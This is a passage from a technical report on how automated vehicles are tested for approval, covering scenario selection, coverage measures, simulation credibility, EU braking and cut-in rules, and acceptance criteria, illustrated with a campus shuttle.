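| Light | 20 lux or more | 25 lux |

If the shuttle did not brake, it would cover the 9 m in 1.6 seconds. By then the pedestrian would be 1.25 m into its path, so a shuttle 2 m wide would hit them. Gentle braking at 2.4 m/s² would not prevent this, because the shuttle would need 12 m to stop, including a one-second reaction. The scenario is critical because the shuttle has to make an emergency stop. The Commission assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s² for emergencies involving pedestrians, even with standing passengers on board. At that rate, with the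 same reaction time, the shuttle stops after 8.1 m, 0.9 m short of the pedestrian.

If the pedestrian had come into view at 8 m, the shuttle would have hit them at between 4 and 5 km/h. Engineers can therefore infer little about the rest of the range from one successful run at 9 m, and they need more tests near the distance at which the outcome changes. From 4 m at the same speed, the shuttle would reach the pedestrian in about 0.7 seconds, before its brakes came on, so the test would not measure its braking. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore restricts critical cases to those the vehicle can handle with its normal capabilities.

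The manufacturer must support its ranges with evidence, such as recorded driving behaviour or crash data. But the Commission says the ranges for critical scenarios should not be limited to values already in a database. The Commission's rule on avoiding people who cross in plain view covers pedestrians at up to 5 km/h and cyclists at up to 15 km/h. A pedestrian maximum of 5 km/h is too low for a campus where students run to lectures, so the logical scenario goes up to 10 km/h.

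Choosing the concrete cases is the least developed part of the procedure. Ciuffo and colleagues state that their guidance includes no method for turning generated scenarios into a concrete catalogue. In 2026, the European Commission partly filled this gap for valet parking with a ready-made list of tests, but it did not change the general method.

### Where scenarios come from

Scenarios come from experts and from data. Experts can work forwards from a broken part to the harm it might cause, or backwards from a harm to its possible causes. Starting from "the shuttle hits a pedestrian", an engineer might identify a van that blocks the view, water on the scanner's lens, or a late braking command. This analysis can produce scenarios that have never happened, but it is limited to those that somebody imagines.

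It also leaves out how likely each scenario is. Ciuffo and colleagues want a later analysis to add frequency and severity for every scenario the experts generate, even if the analyst then labels some implausible. That way, nobody can drop a scenario without recording why.

Crash records show what injures people, but mostly when humans drive. They include many crashes involving drunk drivers and few caused by automated perception errors, such as mistaking street art for a bus. Drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, and a private campus road may have no crash records.

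Recordings of ordinary driving also capture near misses, with speeds and distances that engineers can use to set ranges. But they contain few rare events. If a pedestrian steps out dangerously from behind a van once in 10,000 laps, and the shuttle makes 50 laps a day, a year of recordings will include about two examples. Recordings can also miss whole types of road. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives the example of roundabouts, which randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover well enough.

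### Counting combinations

Suppose the engineers describe each scenario by ten attributes, such as rain, light and the shuttle's speed, and divide each attribute into four values. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, a track team would need about two years of continuous testing. A simulator could run the tests faster, but each additional attribute multiplies the number of combinations by four.

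Covering every pair of values is much easier. Ten attributes with four values each make 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 settings, so there are 720 pairs of values. Each test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 of these pairs at once. According to NIST, the US standards institute, *n* attributes with *v* values each have *v*ᵗ × C(*n*, *t*) combinations of size *t*, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes from *n*.

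| Size of combination | Number to cover | Lower limit on number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 10 (all) | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Real test sets are somewhat larger than these lower limits, but a few dozen tests can cover all the pairs. Engineers call such a set a covering array. Its size grows roughly as *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of attributes, *v* is the number of values each can take, and *t* is the size of the combinations to be covered (two for pairs). Going from ten attributes to twenty therefore adds only about 30% to the tests, while going from four values to eight quadruples the number needed to cover all pairs.

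Evidence about software faults supports testing small combinations of conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors trigger most failures and that progressively fewer involve three, four or more. NIST has seen no failure that needed more than six. In several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

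Covering every pair of attribute values is not enough for the shuttle, because its dangerous mixture of wet road, low sun and a crowd involves three attributes. A pairwise set of 30 tests can include at most 30 of the 64 possible combinations of values for any three attributes. Even covering combinations of three or more attributes gives weaker assurance for a neural network than for ordinary software, because two camera images with identical attribute values may still produce different results. NIST's evidence does not show that the six-factor limit holds for neural networks. Its *Autonomous Systems Assurance* describes existing coverage measures as badly inadequate for many problems with autonomous systems.

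A covering array can also miss the edges of a range, since "light rain" might be tested at any value between 0 and 2.5 mm/h. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore adds boundary values to an array of two-way or three-way combinations, and links each scenario to the malfunctions it tests so that an auditor can trace them. Before building an array, engineers have to remove combinations outside the ODD, such as the shuttle driving at 20 km/h in 4 mm/h of rain.

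Some measures merge several kinds of coverage into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), on testing in driving simulators, combines the coverage of single attributes with the coverage of pairs, using weights that the tester chooses. With equal weights, a test set that covers every value but only 60% of the pairs scores 80%. An authority cannot tell from the score alone which pairs are missing, so it should ask for a list of them.

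### Weighting by exposure

A coverage measure usually gives a combination the same weight whether it occurs every hour or once in ten years. This suits a search for faults, but an estimate of risk has to reflect how often each situation occurs. Suppose the shuttle fails 0.1% of its dry tests and 2% of its wet ones, and the engineers ran equal numbers of both. The plain average is 1.05%. If only 5% of real encounters happen in the wet, the expected failure rate is

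0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%.

Wet weather accounts for a twentieth of the encounters but more than half of the failures. A manufacturer that tested only in proportion to exposure would run just one test in twenty in the conditions where most failures occur.

The weights depend on good data, which may not exist. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that crash and driving data are hard to break down by the conditions of a particular ODD. Databases also differ in how they record severity, and the most severe events are scarce.

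Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, at the German Aerospace Center, separate completeness (whether the data include every required combination) from representativeness (whether they follow the expected distribution). For each attribute, they take the expected distribution from real data if possible, then from simulation, then from a physical assumption, and finally from expert judgement or existing standards. They compare it with the test data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

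*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P* is the expected share of each value and *Q* its share in the data. A result of 0 means a perfect match. The researchers suggest treating anything below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or above as a fail, though no regulator has set these thresholds. They rejected the chi-squared test, a standard alternative, as unsuitable for large data sets.

Suppose the campus is dry 80% of the time, has light rain 15% of the time and heavier rain 5% of the time, and the engineers split their tests equally between the three. With natural logarithms, *D* is 0.49, which the researchers class as poor, but the equal split is still sensible for finding faults in rain. A large enough data set can be complete and also close to the expected distribution, because completeness needs only one example of each combination and the rest can follow that distribution.

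### Attributes missing from the list

Full coverage includes only the attributes listed in the ODD table. The shuttle's table has thirteen attributes, from rain to connectivity, but does not include parked vans. The engineers could therefore test every combination in the table and never run a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. The practical remedy is to keep comparing the list with new evidence. Ciuffo and colleagues add an attribute when the existing ones cannot describe a real event, and widen an attribute's expected range when the event's value falls outside it. Either change creates new combinations to test.

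Adding an attribute lowers the coverage figure. If engineers have tested all 720 pairs and then add an eleventh attribute with four values, the total rises to 880 pairs and coverage drops to 82%, even though they have lost no tests. A buyer who rewards a high percentage may discourage the supplier from adding attributes. It would be more useful to ask when the supplier last added one and which event prompted it.

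### A coverage method for large domains

European aviation guidance asks applicants to show that their tests cover the whole ODD, but it does not prescribe a method. In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), proposed one with five steps:

1. Group related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, provided this hides no difference that matters for safety.
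2. Work out how the attributes depend on one another, and separate exact physical relationships from statistical ones.
3. Use these relationships to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each remaining attribute into bins, with narrower bins where small differences affect safety more.
5. Check which combinations of bins contain at least one test, turn the empty ones into new scenarios, and repeat until none is empty.

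They tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has five variables: the height difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Divided into the chosen bins, these variables produce 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced them to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

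They then removed height differences that the aircraft could not close in time. With a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute and a danger zone of 100 feet, a conflict in 10 seconds is possible only if the aircraft start within about 630 feet of each other in height. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, 60% fewer.

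The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the researchers removed the combinations they considered impossible or harmless, the data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416, or 2.62%. More than two-thirds of the combinations that the earlier simulations had reached were among those removed. The simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low percentages are not a basis for judging VerticalCAS, but they do show that a large number of runs does not guarantee high coverage.

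Most of the reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, came from narrowing the question rather than from proving that combinations were harmless. The result therefore does not apply when the other aircraft climbs or descends. Removing diverging aircraft is also debatable, because faulty advice could turn them back towards each other, and tests that skip those states would miss the fault.

Stefani and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It had so few variables that they did not need the grouping step, and they used equal bins instead of adapting them to the risk. They also stress that a bin counts as covered once a test reaches it, whether or not the system behaved correctly there. Covering the ODD's attributes also does not guarantee coverage of the features a neural network has learned.

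The physical argument is harder to apply to streets. In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 2.8 m, so the shuttle's engineers might exclude anyone standing 4 m from its path. But a child running at 10 km/h covers 5.6 m in that time and could reach the path. The aircraft's maximum vertical speed was part of its ODD, but the shuttle's manufacturer can't limit how fast pedestrians move.

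### Extending test results with proofs

Engineers can also concentrate testing on the conditions they know least about, if they can prove that the system works in the others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The tool splits a system into components and gives each a contract, which states that the component will behave in a certain way if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulated tests, a proof that the proof checker Lean verifies, or an assumption that the user declares. The tool combines the contracts into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement.

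One of their examples is a car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The researchers assume that the radar is accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. This proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, and the researchers spent all their testing time on the other 65%.

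If the proof holds in 35% of situations, and tests show that the system works at least 90% of the time in the rest, then the system works at least 93.5% of the time overall (0.35 × 100% + 0.65 × 90%).

After eight hours of simulation, the tool established that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system without the proof, both at 99.8% confidence. Within 15 minutes, the combined method had passed the bound that ordinary testing reached in eight hours. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proof covered 53% of situations and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. Both systems were simplified, and a bound of 94.59% would be far too low for a real car. The study supports the claim that adding proofs gives a higher bound from the same amount of testing, but it doesn't show that either system is safe.

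The gain depends on several assumptions. If the radar's guarantee is wrong, the tests will not reveal the error, because the researchers skipped the situations in which they relied on that guarantee. The 35% is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent and the simulated mix of weather and traffic matches the real one. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

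For the campus shuttle, the sensor guarantees would probably be the main obstacle. A supplier may be able to guarantee that a laser measures distance to within a few centimetres in dry air. But the shuttle also has to recognise the pedestrian partly hidden behind the van, and the camera that might do so is the only sensor in the braking example without a guarantee.

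## Track, road and simulation tests, and their pass marks

Once a scenario has fixed values, engineers can run it in a simulator, on a closed track or, if it is safe enough, on a public road. Each setting gives different evidence, so EU approval draws on all three. The draft UN global technical regulation also requires them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

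### What each kind of test can show

A simulator can run the campus shuttle's encounter with a pedestrian behind a van thousands of times overnight, with small changes in speed, distance and rain, without putting anyone at risk. But the results are only as good as the models of the sensors, the brakes and the pedestrian. If the model of the laser scanner leaves out the effect of water on the lens, no number of runs will show that water blocks the scanner's view.

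Engineers can replace parts of a simulation with real components. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's real control unit receives simulated signals. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a whole vehicle drives on a track or test bed in partly virtual surroundings. Replayed recordings of traffic don't react to the vehicle being tested. A recorded cyclist keeps riding whatever the shuttle does, so the replay can test whether the shuttle detects the cyclist but not how the two would get past each other.

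A track test uses the real tyres, brakes and sensors, and the team can repeat a run with a dummy on a moving platform. Track tests are slow and expensive, and the dummy has to look like a person to every type of sensor on the vehicle.

On a public road, the vehicle encounters people who are not following a script. Testers cannot stage dangerous events there or repeat those that happen by chance, and a month of driving may not include any.

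PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, developed tests for approving AI-based vehicles, including urban shuttles. Hussain, Caritey and colleagues set out the project's requirements in *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*. They put the road test last, after the vehicle has passed every other test and the testing body has assessed the risk.

### The minimum list of tests

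The European Commission lists 13 groups of tests and assigns most of them to a track or a road:

| Tests | Where | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Track | At least five minutes; a swerving vehicle ahead; another close alongside |
| Lane changes | Track | A lane that ends; a motorcycle approaching from behind |
| Road layouts | Road | T-junctions, crossroads, roundabouts |
| Traffic rules and infrastructure | Road | New speed limits, an officer directing traffic, roadworks |
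| Obstacles and people in the lane | Track | A stationary car; a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h; a fallen bicycle |
| Harmless objects | Track | A manhole lid or a small branch |
| Following | Track | A vehicle ahead that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more |
| Cut-ins | Track | A car, motorcycle or bicycle that enters the lane close ahead |
| Cut-outs | Track | A vehicle ahead that swerves away and reveals an obstacle |
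| Parking | Road | Different spaces and slopes; another vehicle taking the space |
| Car parks | Not stated | A hidden pedestrian; a small obstacle after a ramp |
| Motorways | Not stated | Entry, exit and toll stations |
| Switching between manual and automated driving | Not stated | With doors open; with obstacles around the vehicle |

The campus shuttle would skip the motorway and lane-change tests, which fall outside its ODD, but it would still have to follow vehicles, avoid people and handle cut-ins.

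The harmless-object tests keep a vehicle from passing the other tests by braking hard for everything, even a leaf. Such a vehicle would rarely hit a pedestrian, but following traffic might run into it. A vehicle under test must therefore not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over. The tests must also confirm that it does not block the lane by making too many safe stops.

The pass criteria apply to every safety-relevant combination of speed, curvature, brightness and other conditions in the ODD, including combinations that nobody tests, for which the manufacturer must satisfy the authority with other evidence. The list sets a minimum duration for lane keeping but no number of repeats for any test. Repeats matter because a vehicle that fails one run in ten still has a 90% chance of passing a single run.

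### The cut-in rule

When another vehicle cuts in, the gap may be too short for any vehicle to avoid a crash. The European Commission therefore requires the ADS to avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is above a set threshold.

The threshold follows from the distance needed to brake. Suppose the vehicle is closing on the other car at speed *v*:

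1. The vehicle takes time *ρ* to start braking, and the gap shrinks by *vρ*.
2. The braking builds up evenly to its maximum, *β*, over a time *τ*. This uses almost the same distance as waiting for *τ*/2 and then braking fully at once, so the gap shrinks by a further *vτ*/2.
3. At full braking, the vehicle closes another *v*²/(2*β*) before it matches the other car's speed.

The gap must be at least the sum of these distances. Dividing by *v* gives

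required time to collision = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2.

The approximation in the second step overstates the distance by about 2 cm at most. The formula also assumes the other car keeps a constant speed.

The Commission sets *ρ* at 0.1 seconds. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, *β* is 2.4 m/s² and *τ* is 0.12 seconds. For other vehicles, *β* is 6 m/s² and *τ* is 0.3 seconds. A closing speed of 20 km/h is 5.56 m/s, so the thresholds are

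5.56/4.8 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 1.32 s with standing or unbelted passengers, and

5.56/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.71 s otherwise.

Both match the regulation's own table. Some of its other values are below, with the corresponding gaps added:

| Closing speed | Standing or unbelted passengers | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.74 s (2.1 m) | 0.48 s (1.3 m) |
| 20 km/h | 1.32 s (7.3 m) | 0.71 s (4.0 m) |
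| 40 km/h | 2.47 s (27 m) | 1.18 s (13 m) |
| 60 km/h | 3.63 s (61 m) | 1.64 s (27 m) |

A vehicle that brakes gently takes longer to slow down, so it has to detect the other car earlier. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, a vehicle with standing passengers has to react when the other car is 7.3 m away, while one with belted passengers can wait until the gap is 4 m.

The longer threshold also makes the test easier to pass. If a car cuts in one second ahead at this closing speed, a robotaxi with belted passengers must avoid a collision, but a shuttle with standing passengers need not. The rule allows more collisions between vehicles so that fewer passengers are thrown to the floor. The harder braking of 6 m/s² still applies for cyclists and pedestrians.

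The rule, with its reaction time of 0.1 seconds, applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. The cut-in counts as starting when that road user is more than 30 cm into the lane. The vehicle therefore has at least 0.82 seconds from first sight to the start of braking. In the tightest case at 20 km/h, the campus shuttle, with its assumed one-second reaction, would start to brake 0.18 seconds late. Braking at 2.4 m/s², it would hit the other vehicle at about 8 km/h.

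The thresholds apply in all weather. Braking at 6 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of about 0.6 between tyre and road, far more than snow provides. A manufacturer that includes snow in the ODD will probably have to make the vehicle drive more slowly on it, so that the closing speed is lower when another vehicle cuts in.

### Vehicles ahead, pedestrians and cyclists

If the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and no other vehicle has cut in, the ADS must avoid a collision in every case. This is stricter than the cut-in rule because the ADS sets its own following distance. The campus shuttle needs 12 m to stop gently from 20 km/h, while a van braking at 6 m/s² from the same speed needs 2.6 m, so the shuttle must stay at least 9.4 m behind the van or be ready to brake harder.

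The European Commission requires an ADS driving at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting people who cross in plain view at up to 5 km/h on foot or 15 km/h by bicycle, whatever manoeuvre it is performing. If the person moves faster and a collision is unavoidable, the ADS may switch to reducing the collision's severity, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the ADS must reduce the vehicle's impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can therefore hit a hidden pedestrian at 30 km/h and still pass.

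This rule works badly for slow vehicles. A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h can only achieve a 20 km/h reduction by avoiding the impact entirely. On a literal reading, the campus shuttle fails if it hits a hidden pedestrian at 5 km/h, though that impact is much less dangerous than one at 30 km/h. The Commission lets manufacturers depart from the set values if they document their assumptions and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It also wants those assumptions supported by monitoring data from vehicles in service, which a new model does not yet have.

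Several other braking limits appear in the regulation:

| Deceleration | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 2.4 m/s² | Limit in normal driving with standing or unbelted passengers |
| 3 m/s² | The hardest braking that a turning or crossing vehicle may force on traffic with priority |
| 4 m/s² | Target maximum for a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| 5 m/s² | Limit when the object ahead is harmless |
| 6 m/s² | Emergency braking, except when a vehicle cuts in ahead of standing or unbelted passengers |

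Since the 2.4 m/s² limit includes cornering, a shuttle can brake less hard in a bend. The Commission also limits the rate of change of acceleration to 5 m/s³, because a sudden jolt can knock over a standing passenger even under mild braking. At that rate, the shuttle needs 0.48 seconds to reach 2.4 m/s². The cut-in formula uses 0.12 seconds, a quarter of that. The regulation allows this because the comfort limits need not apply in an emergency.

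During a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a safe stop, the ADS should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², though it may exceed this after a severe failure. A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h stops in 3.9 m at 4 m/s² and in 6.4 m at 2.4 m/s². A shuttle with standing passengers and a clear road ahead does not need to brake at the higher rate.

In 2026, the European Commission replaced these collision rules for valet parking with a simpler rule that the car must avoid colliding with anything in its path in the direction of travel, including people who cross and vehicles that cut in. No car can avoid someone who steps out too close in front of it, but the manufacturer can make such collisions less likely by setting a very low maximum speed. The amendment left the general list of tests and the cut-in thresholds unchanged.

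### Faults, the edge of the ODD and absent operators

Engineers test how a vehicle handles a fault by creating one on purpose, which they call fault injection. The European Commission requires the authority to check the response to a fault in any individual unit. Testers put that unit's electrical outputs or mechanical parts into the state that an internal failure would cause. The ADS must detect the fault and judge whether it can still drive. If it cannot, it must make a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn passengers, other road users and any operator.

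Testers could unplug the campus shuttle's laser scanner while the shuttle is moving at 20 km/h. This fault is fairly easy to detect because the data stop. A harder test would be for the scanner to keep sending its last good picture of an empty road. The shuttle would then have to detect that the picture had stopped changing, or that it did not match the camera image.

The European Commission's 2026 rules set more specific tests for valet parking. Testers cover a sensor that watches the car's path, cut a sensor's data connection, interrupt the wireless link to the car park, and cause faults in the car and in the car park's equipment. They also place objects that are hard for sensors to detect, such as those with a very uniform surface or little contrast with the background.

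The form for type-approval results refers to tests under "single failure". An authority that tested faults only one at a time would miss a case in which the shuttle's scanner fails while the link to the remote operator is down. The shuttle's manufacturer should test such combinations if one cause, such as a loss of electrical power, could produce both faults.

The authority must also check what happens when the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD. The European Commission lets testers create the conditions for this artificially, so they do not have to wait for bad weather. They could feed the shuttle false readings from its rain gauge and check that it slows down, heads for the next stop and makes a safe stop at the rainfall rates set in its ODD. This would test the shuttle's response to a reading, but not whether the gauge measures real rain correctly or whether the shuttle can see a child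 in rain just below the limit. For the road test, Hussain and colleagues ask testers to confirm that nobody can switch on the system outside its ODD.

If the vehicle relies on a remote operator, the authority has to test both connection problems and the operator's absence. Under the shuttle's ODD, a lost connection triggers a safe stop after two seconds, but an operator leaving the desk doesn't trigger that rule because the connection still works. Testers could block the shuttle's path with a van, have it request help and leave the request unanswered. The manufacturer's documents must explain how the system handles a failed request, and the test checks whether it behaves that way.

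### When a simulation is believable

The European Commission lets manufacturers use simulation for scenarios that are difficult to run on a track or road. Before relying on the results, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation is credible. This involves several kinds of evidence:

- **Records.** The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that it uses for certification and links each result to a version.
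- **Competence.** It explains why it trusts the people who validate the simulator and those who run the tests.
- **Verification.** It checks the code for errors, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and varies the inputs to find which ones affect the results most.
- **Validation.** It compares simulated and physical runs, using measures such as detection rates, positions, speeds and the moment when braking starts.
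- **Uncertainty.** It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, works out the effect on the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary.

The manufacturer can validate the sensor model, the vehicle model and the surroundings separately or together. Separate checks make it easier to find the cause of an error, but small errors in each model can combine. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests to check the complete simulator.

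The regulation sets no numerical tolerance for the gap between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer chooses one and justifies it for the purpose of the test. Suppose the campus shuttle's engineers run the hidden-pedestrian scenario 20 times on a track, and the real shuttle stops up to 0.7 m beyond where the simulated one does. They could then count a simulated run as a pass only if the shuttle stops at least 0.7 m short of the pedestrian. When the pedestrian comes into view at 9 m, the simulated shuttle stops 0.9 m short and passes. At 8.7 m it stops 0.6 m short and does not pass, even though the simulator shows no collision. A careful engineer would use a larger margin, since 20 runs are unlikely to include the worst case.

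Agreement on a dry track is also weak evidence of agreement in fog, because fog affects the sensors rather than the brakes. In the PRISSMA project, Regnier, Piperno and colleagues planned to compare simulated fog with real droplets in an indoor fog and rain facility (*Second Controlled Environment Test Campaign as Part of the Global Homologation Process*). The project's methods included running the same pedestrian detector on both sets of images. This is more useful than asking people whether the simulated fog looks realistic, because a detector may rely on features that people ignore.

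The project also tried combining track testing with simulation. In *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues describe testing a real car on a track with virtual obstacles added to its lidar data, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind another object. The team repeated that scenario with a physical dummy for comparison. This method tests the car's response safely, but it cannot show that the lidar would detect a real pedestrian, because the lidar never measures the virtual one.

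EU law does not let simulation replace the physical tests on the minimum list, and approval may not rest on simulation alone. These limits make sense because engineers build a simulator from what they know about the vehicle and its surroundings, so it tends to omit the same things they overlooked when designing the vehicle. A physical run can expose such an omission. Engineers also need physical runs to validate the simulator.

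### Who runs the tests

Manufacturers run most of the tests. In a 2025 addendum to their guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues describe the authority's main task as checking the manufacturer's evidence. The authority and the manufacturer agree on test values so that the tests cover enough of each scenario. The authority then chooses which tests to run itself or witness, often through a technical service, a testing body that acts for it. It must conduct some physical tests but decides how many.

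The same approach applies to traffic rules. If the ODD covers several countries, the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle obeys each country's rules, but the authority does not have to test it in every country. The authority does not need its own simulator either, but it has to approve the manufacturer's simulation methods before the manufacturer uses them for the approval.

Ciuffo and colleagues treat the regulation's list of tests as the minimum for the whole approval, and would let the manufacturer carry out most of them without the authority present. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which introduces the list by saying that the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least the following tests". Read literally, that wording requires the authority to attend every listed test that is relevant to the ODD. The guidance from Ciuffo and colleagues is voluntary, and they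 acknowledge that the regulation prevails in a conflict.

### Tests that a vehicle has not practised

If the tests are public, a manufacturer could overfit its machine-learning system to them. A vehicle trained on thousands of runs with the official dummy crossing at the official 5 km/h might pass the test but miss a real pedestrian with an umbrella. Regnier, Piperno and colleagues, in *Homologation Tests Protocols & Strategy*, expect AI systems to learn any fixed catalogue of critical scenarios. They suggest that the approval body supply secret, randomised scenarios near the limits of the ODD for the manufacturer to run in its simulators.

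PRISSMA's track tests covered four weaknesses:

- **Repeatability:** does the vehicle behave the same way when the team repeats a run?
- **Robustness:** does it still cope when the team changes the speed, angle or visibility?
- **Anticipation:** does it slow down early enough to avoid emergency braking?
- **Overfitting:** does it cope with an unfamiliar version of a standard test, such as two pedestrian dummies, one of which stops just before impact?

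The EU list overlaps with the last three, since the authority can vary the test values and request extra scenarios, and the vehicle must show anticipation around other road users. But the EU has no dedicated repeatability test. The PRISSMA requirements for shuttles also include a field-of-view test, which the EU list lacks. This test checks whether the vehicle detects a pedestrian or motorcycle as far away as its manufacturer claims.

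Piperno and colleagues tried the robustness tests on a prototype Renault Zoe, a Level 1 car with a driver on board. The prototype succeeded more than 90% of the time across all the tests. In ten deliberately severe runs towards a stationary car on an emergency lane, five ended in an impact or needed the driver to intervene. One of these failures happened with mud on the lidar and another with the stationary car at an angle of 25°. In the other three, the prototype was approaching at 60 km/h and the stationary car only partly overlapped its path.

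The two success rates can both be correct because the ten runs came from the most difficult conditions. An authority that saw only the overall rate would not learn that a little mud could cause a failure. Piperno and colleagues therefore recommend first finding the limits of each condition, then concentrating tests around them. If a system's limit is 70 km/h, they consider tests between 60 and 80 km/h much more useful than tests at 30 km/h.

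Single runs can also mislead. At 60 km/h, with three-quarters of the stationary car in its path, the Zoe failed the test without a pedestrian but passed when one stood beside the car. One run of each is not enough to tell whether the pedestrian helped the Zoe detect the obstacle or the difference was luck. None of the three vehicles the project tested behaved in a perfectly repeatable way. Because the project tested only a few prototypes and driver-assistance systems, the results support the choice of tests but do not show how often driverless shuttles would fail them.

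Such findings support giving the authority wide discretion. It can study the manufacturer's safety documents, guess where the vehicle is weak and test it there, using values the vehicle has not been prepared for. The benefit shrinks if the authority agrees every value with the manufacturer long in advance. Hussain and colleagues give the manufacturer less influence by having the technical service alone choose the road route, time of day and weather.

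Discretion over the number of tests is harder to defend. One authority might witness dozens of runs and another only a few, and both could follow the guidance. Manufacturers can choose which national authority to apply to, so they may favour one that requires fewer runs. The authority must record why it selected its scenarios, which lets others criticise the choice later, but it does not have to witness a minimum number of runs. The EU could keep the advantages of discretion by letting the authority choose the scenarios, but require a minimum number of unannounced runs near the limits of the ODD.

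## How much evidence is enough

A shuttle can pass every test and still crash too often in service, because tests sample only a few of the situations it will meet. The authority therefore needs an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk or performance that the evidence as a whole must show. ISO's draft specification *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024) has the developer define this criterion as part of the safety strategy, before design and validation. Setting it this early prevents the developer from choosing a criterion to fit the results.

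### Four criteria that can disagree

An authority can compare the vehicle with current manual driving in a comparable service, or with a competent and careful driver. It can instead set a number, such as a maximum rate of deaths per hour, or list scenarios and the collisions the vehicle must avoid in each, as in the EU's cut-in rule.

Suppose human-driven minibuses injure ten people per 10 million km on comparable roads, and drunk or distracted drivers cause four of those injuries. A driverless shuttle that injures eight is safer than manual driving as it is, but more dangerous than a careful driver, who would injure about six. Each criterion accepts some vehicles that another would reject:

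| Criterion | A vehicle it accepts | A vehicle it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable manual driving | Makes mistakes that no attentive person would, but has fewer crashes in total | Passes every listed scenario, but has more crashes in total |
| Competent and careful driver | Exceeds a numerical target on a route where careful people exceed it too | Beats an average that includes drunk drivers, but not a careful driver |
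| Numerical target | Meets the target, but does worse than unusually safe local drivers | Misses the target, but does better than unusually dangerous local drivers |
| Scenario by scenario | Drives so fast past parked vans that it often meets pedestrians too late for the rule to apply | Has very few crashes, one of which the rule required it to avoid |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A low average crash rate cannot show whether that collision was acceptable. Under a scenario criterion, investigators would ask when the child came into view and how fast the car was going.

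EU law combines the four. Besides the general test against manual driving and the list of scenarios, the European Commission requires the manufacturer to set its own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available crash data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. Because the general test concerns overall risk, fewer injuries to passengers could offset more injuries to pedestrians. A separate rule limits this trade-off by forbidding the vehicle to prioritize the lives of people inside it over those of people outside.

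### The competent and careful driver

The draft UN regulation, which is still awaiting adoption, compares an ADS with competent and careful human drivers, but nobody keeps crash statistics for such drivers. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, uses a related benchmark in some of its research, a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Its engineers can compare their system with this driver in a particular conflict, but they cannot readily calculate the driver's crash rate because they do not know how many miles people drive in that state.

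In 2026, delegates at UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the international vehicle rules, debated how manufacturers should apply the comparison. On 31 May, the UK proposed new explanatory text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would have to explain how they define and apply the concept, and allow for differences between countries. They could use a reference driver, such as a model with a fixed reaction time, or judge the vehicle's behaviour. A behavioural check might be whether the shuttle slows beside parked vans, as a careful driver would, even when nobody steps out.

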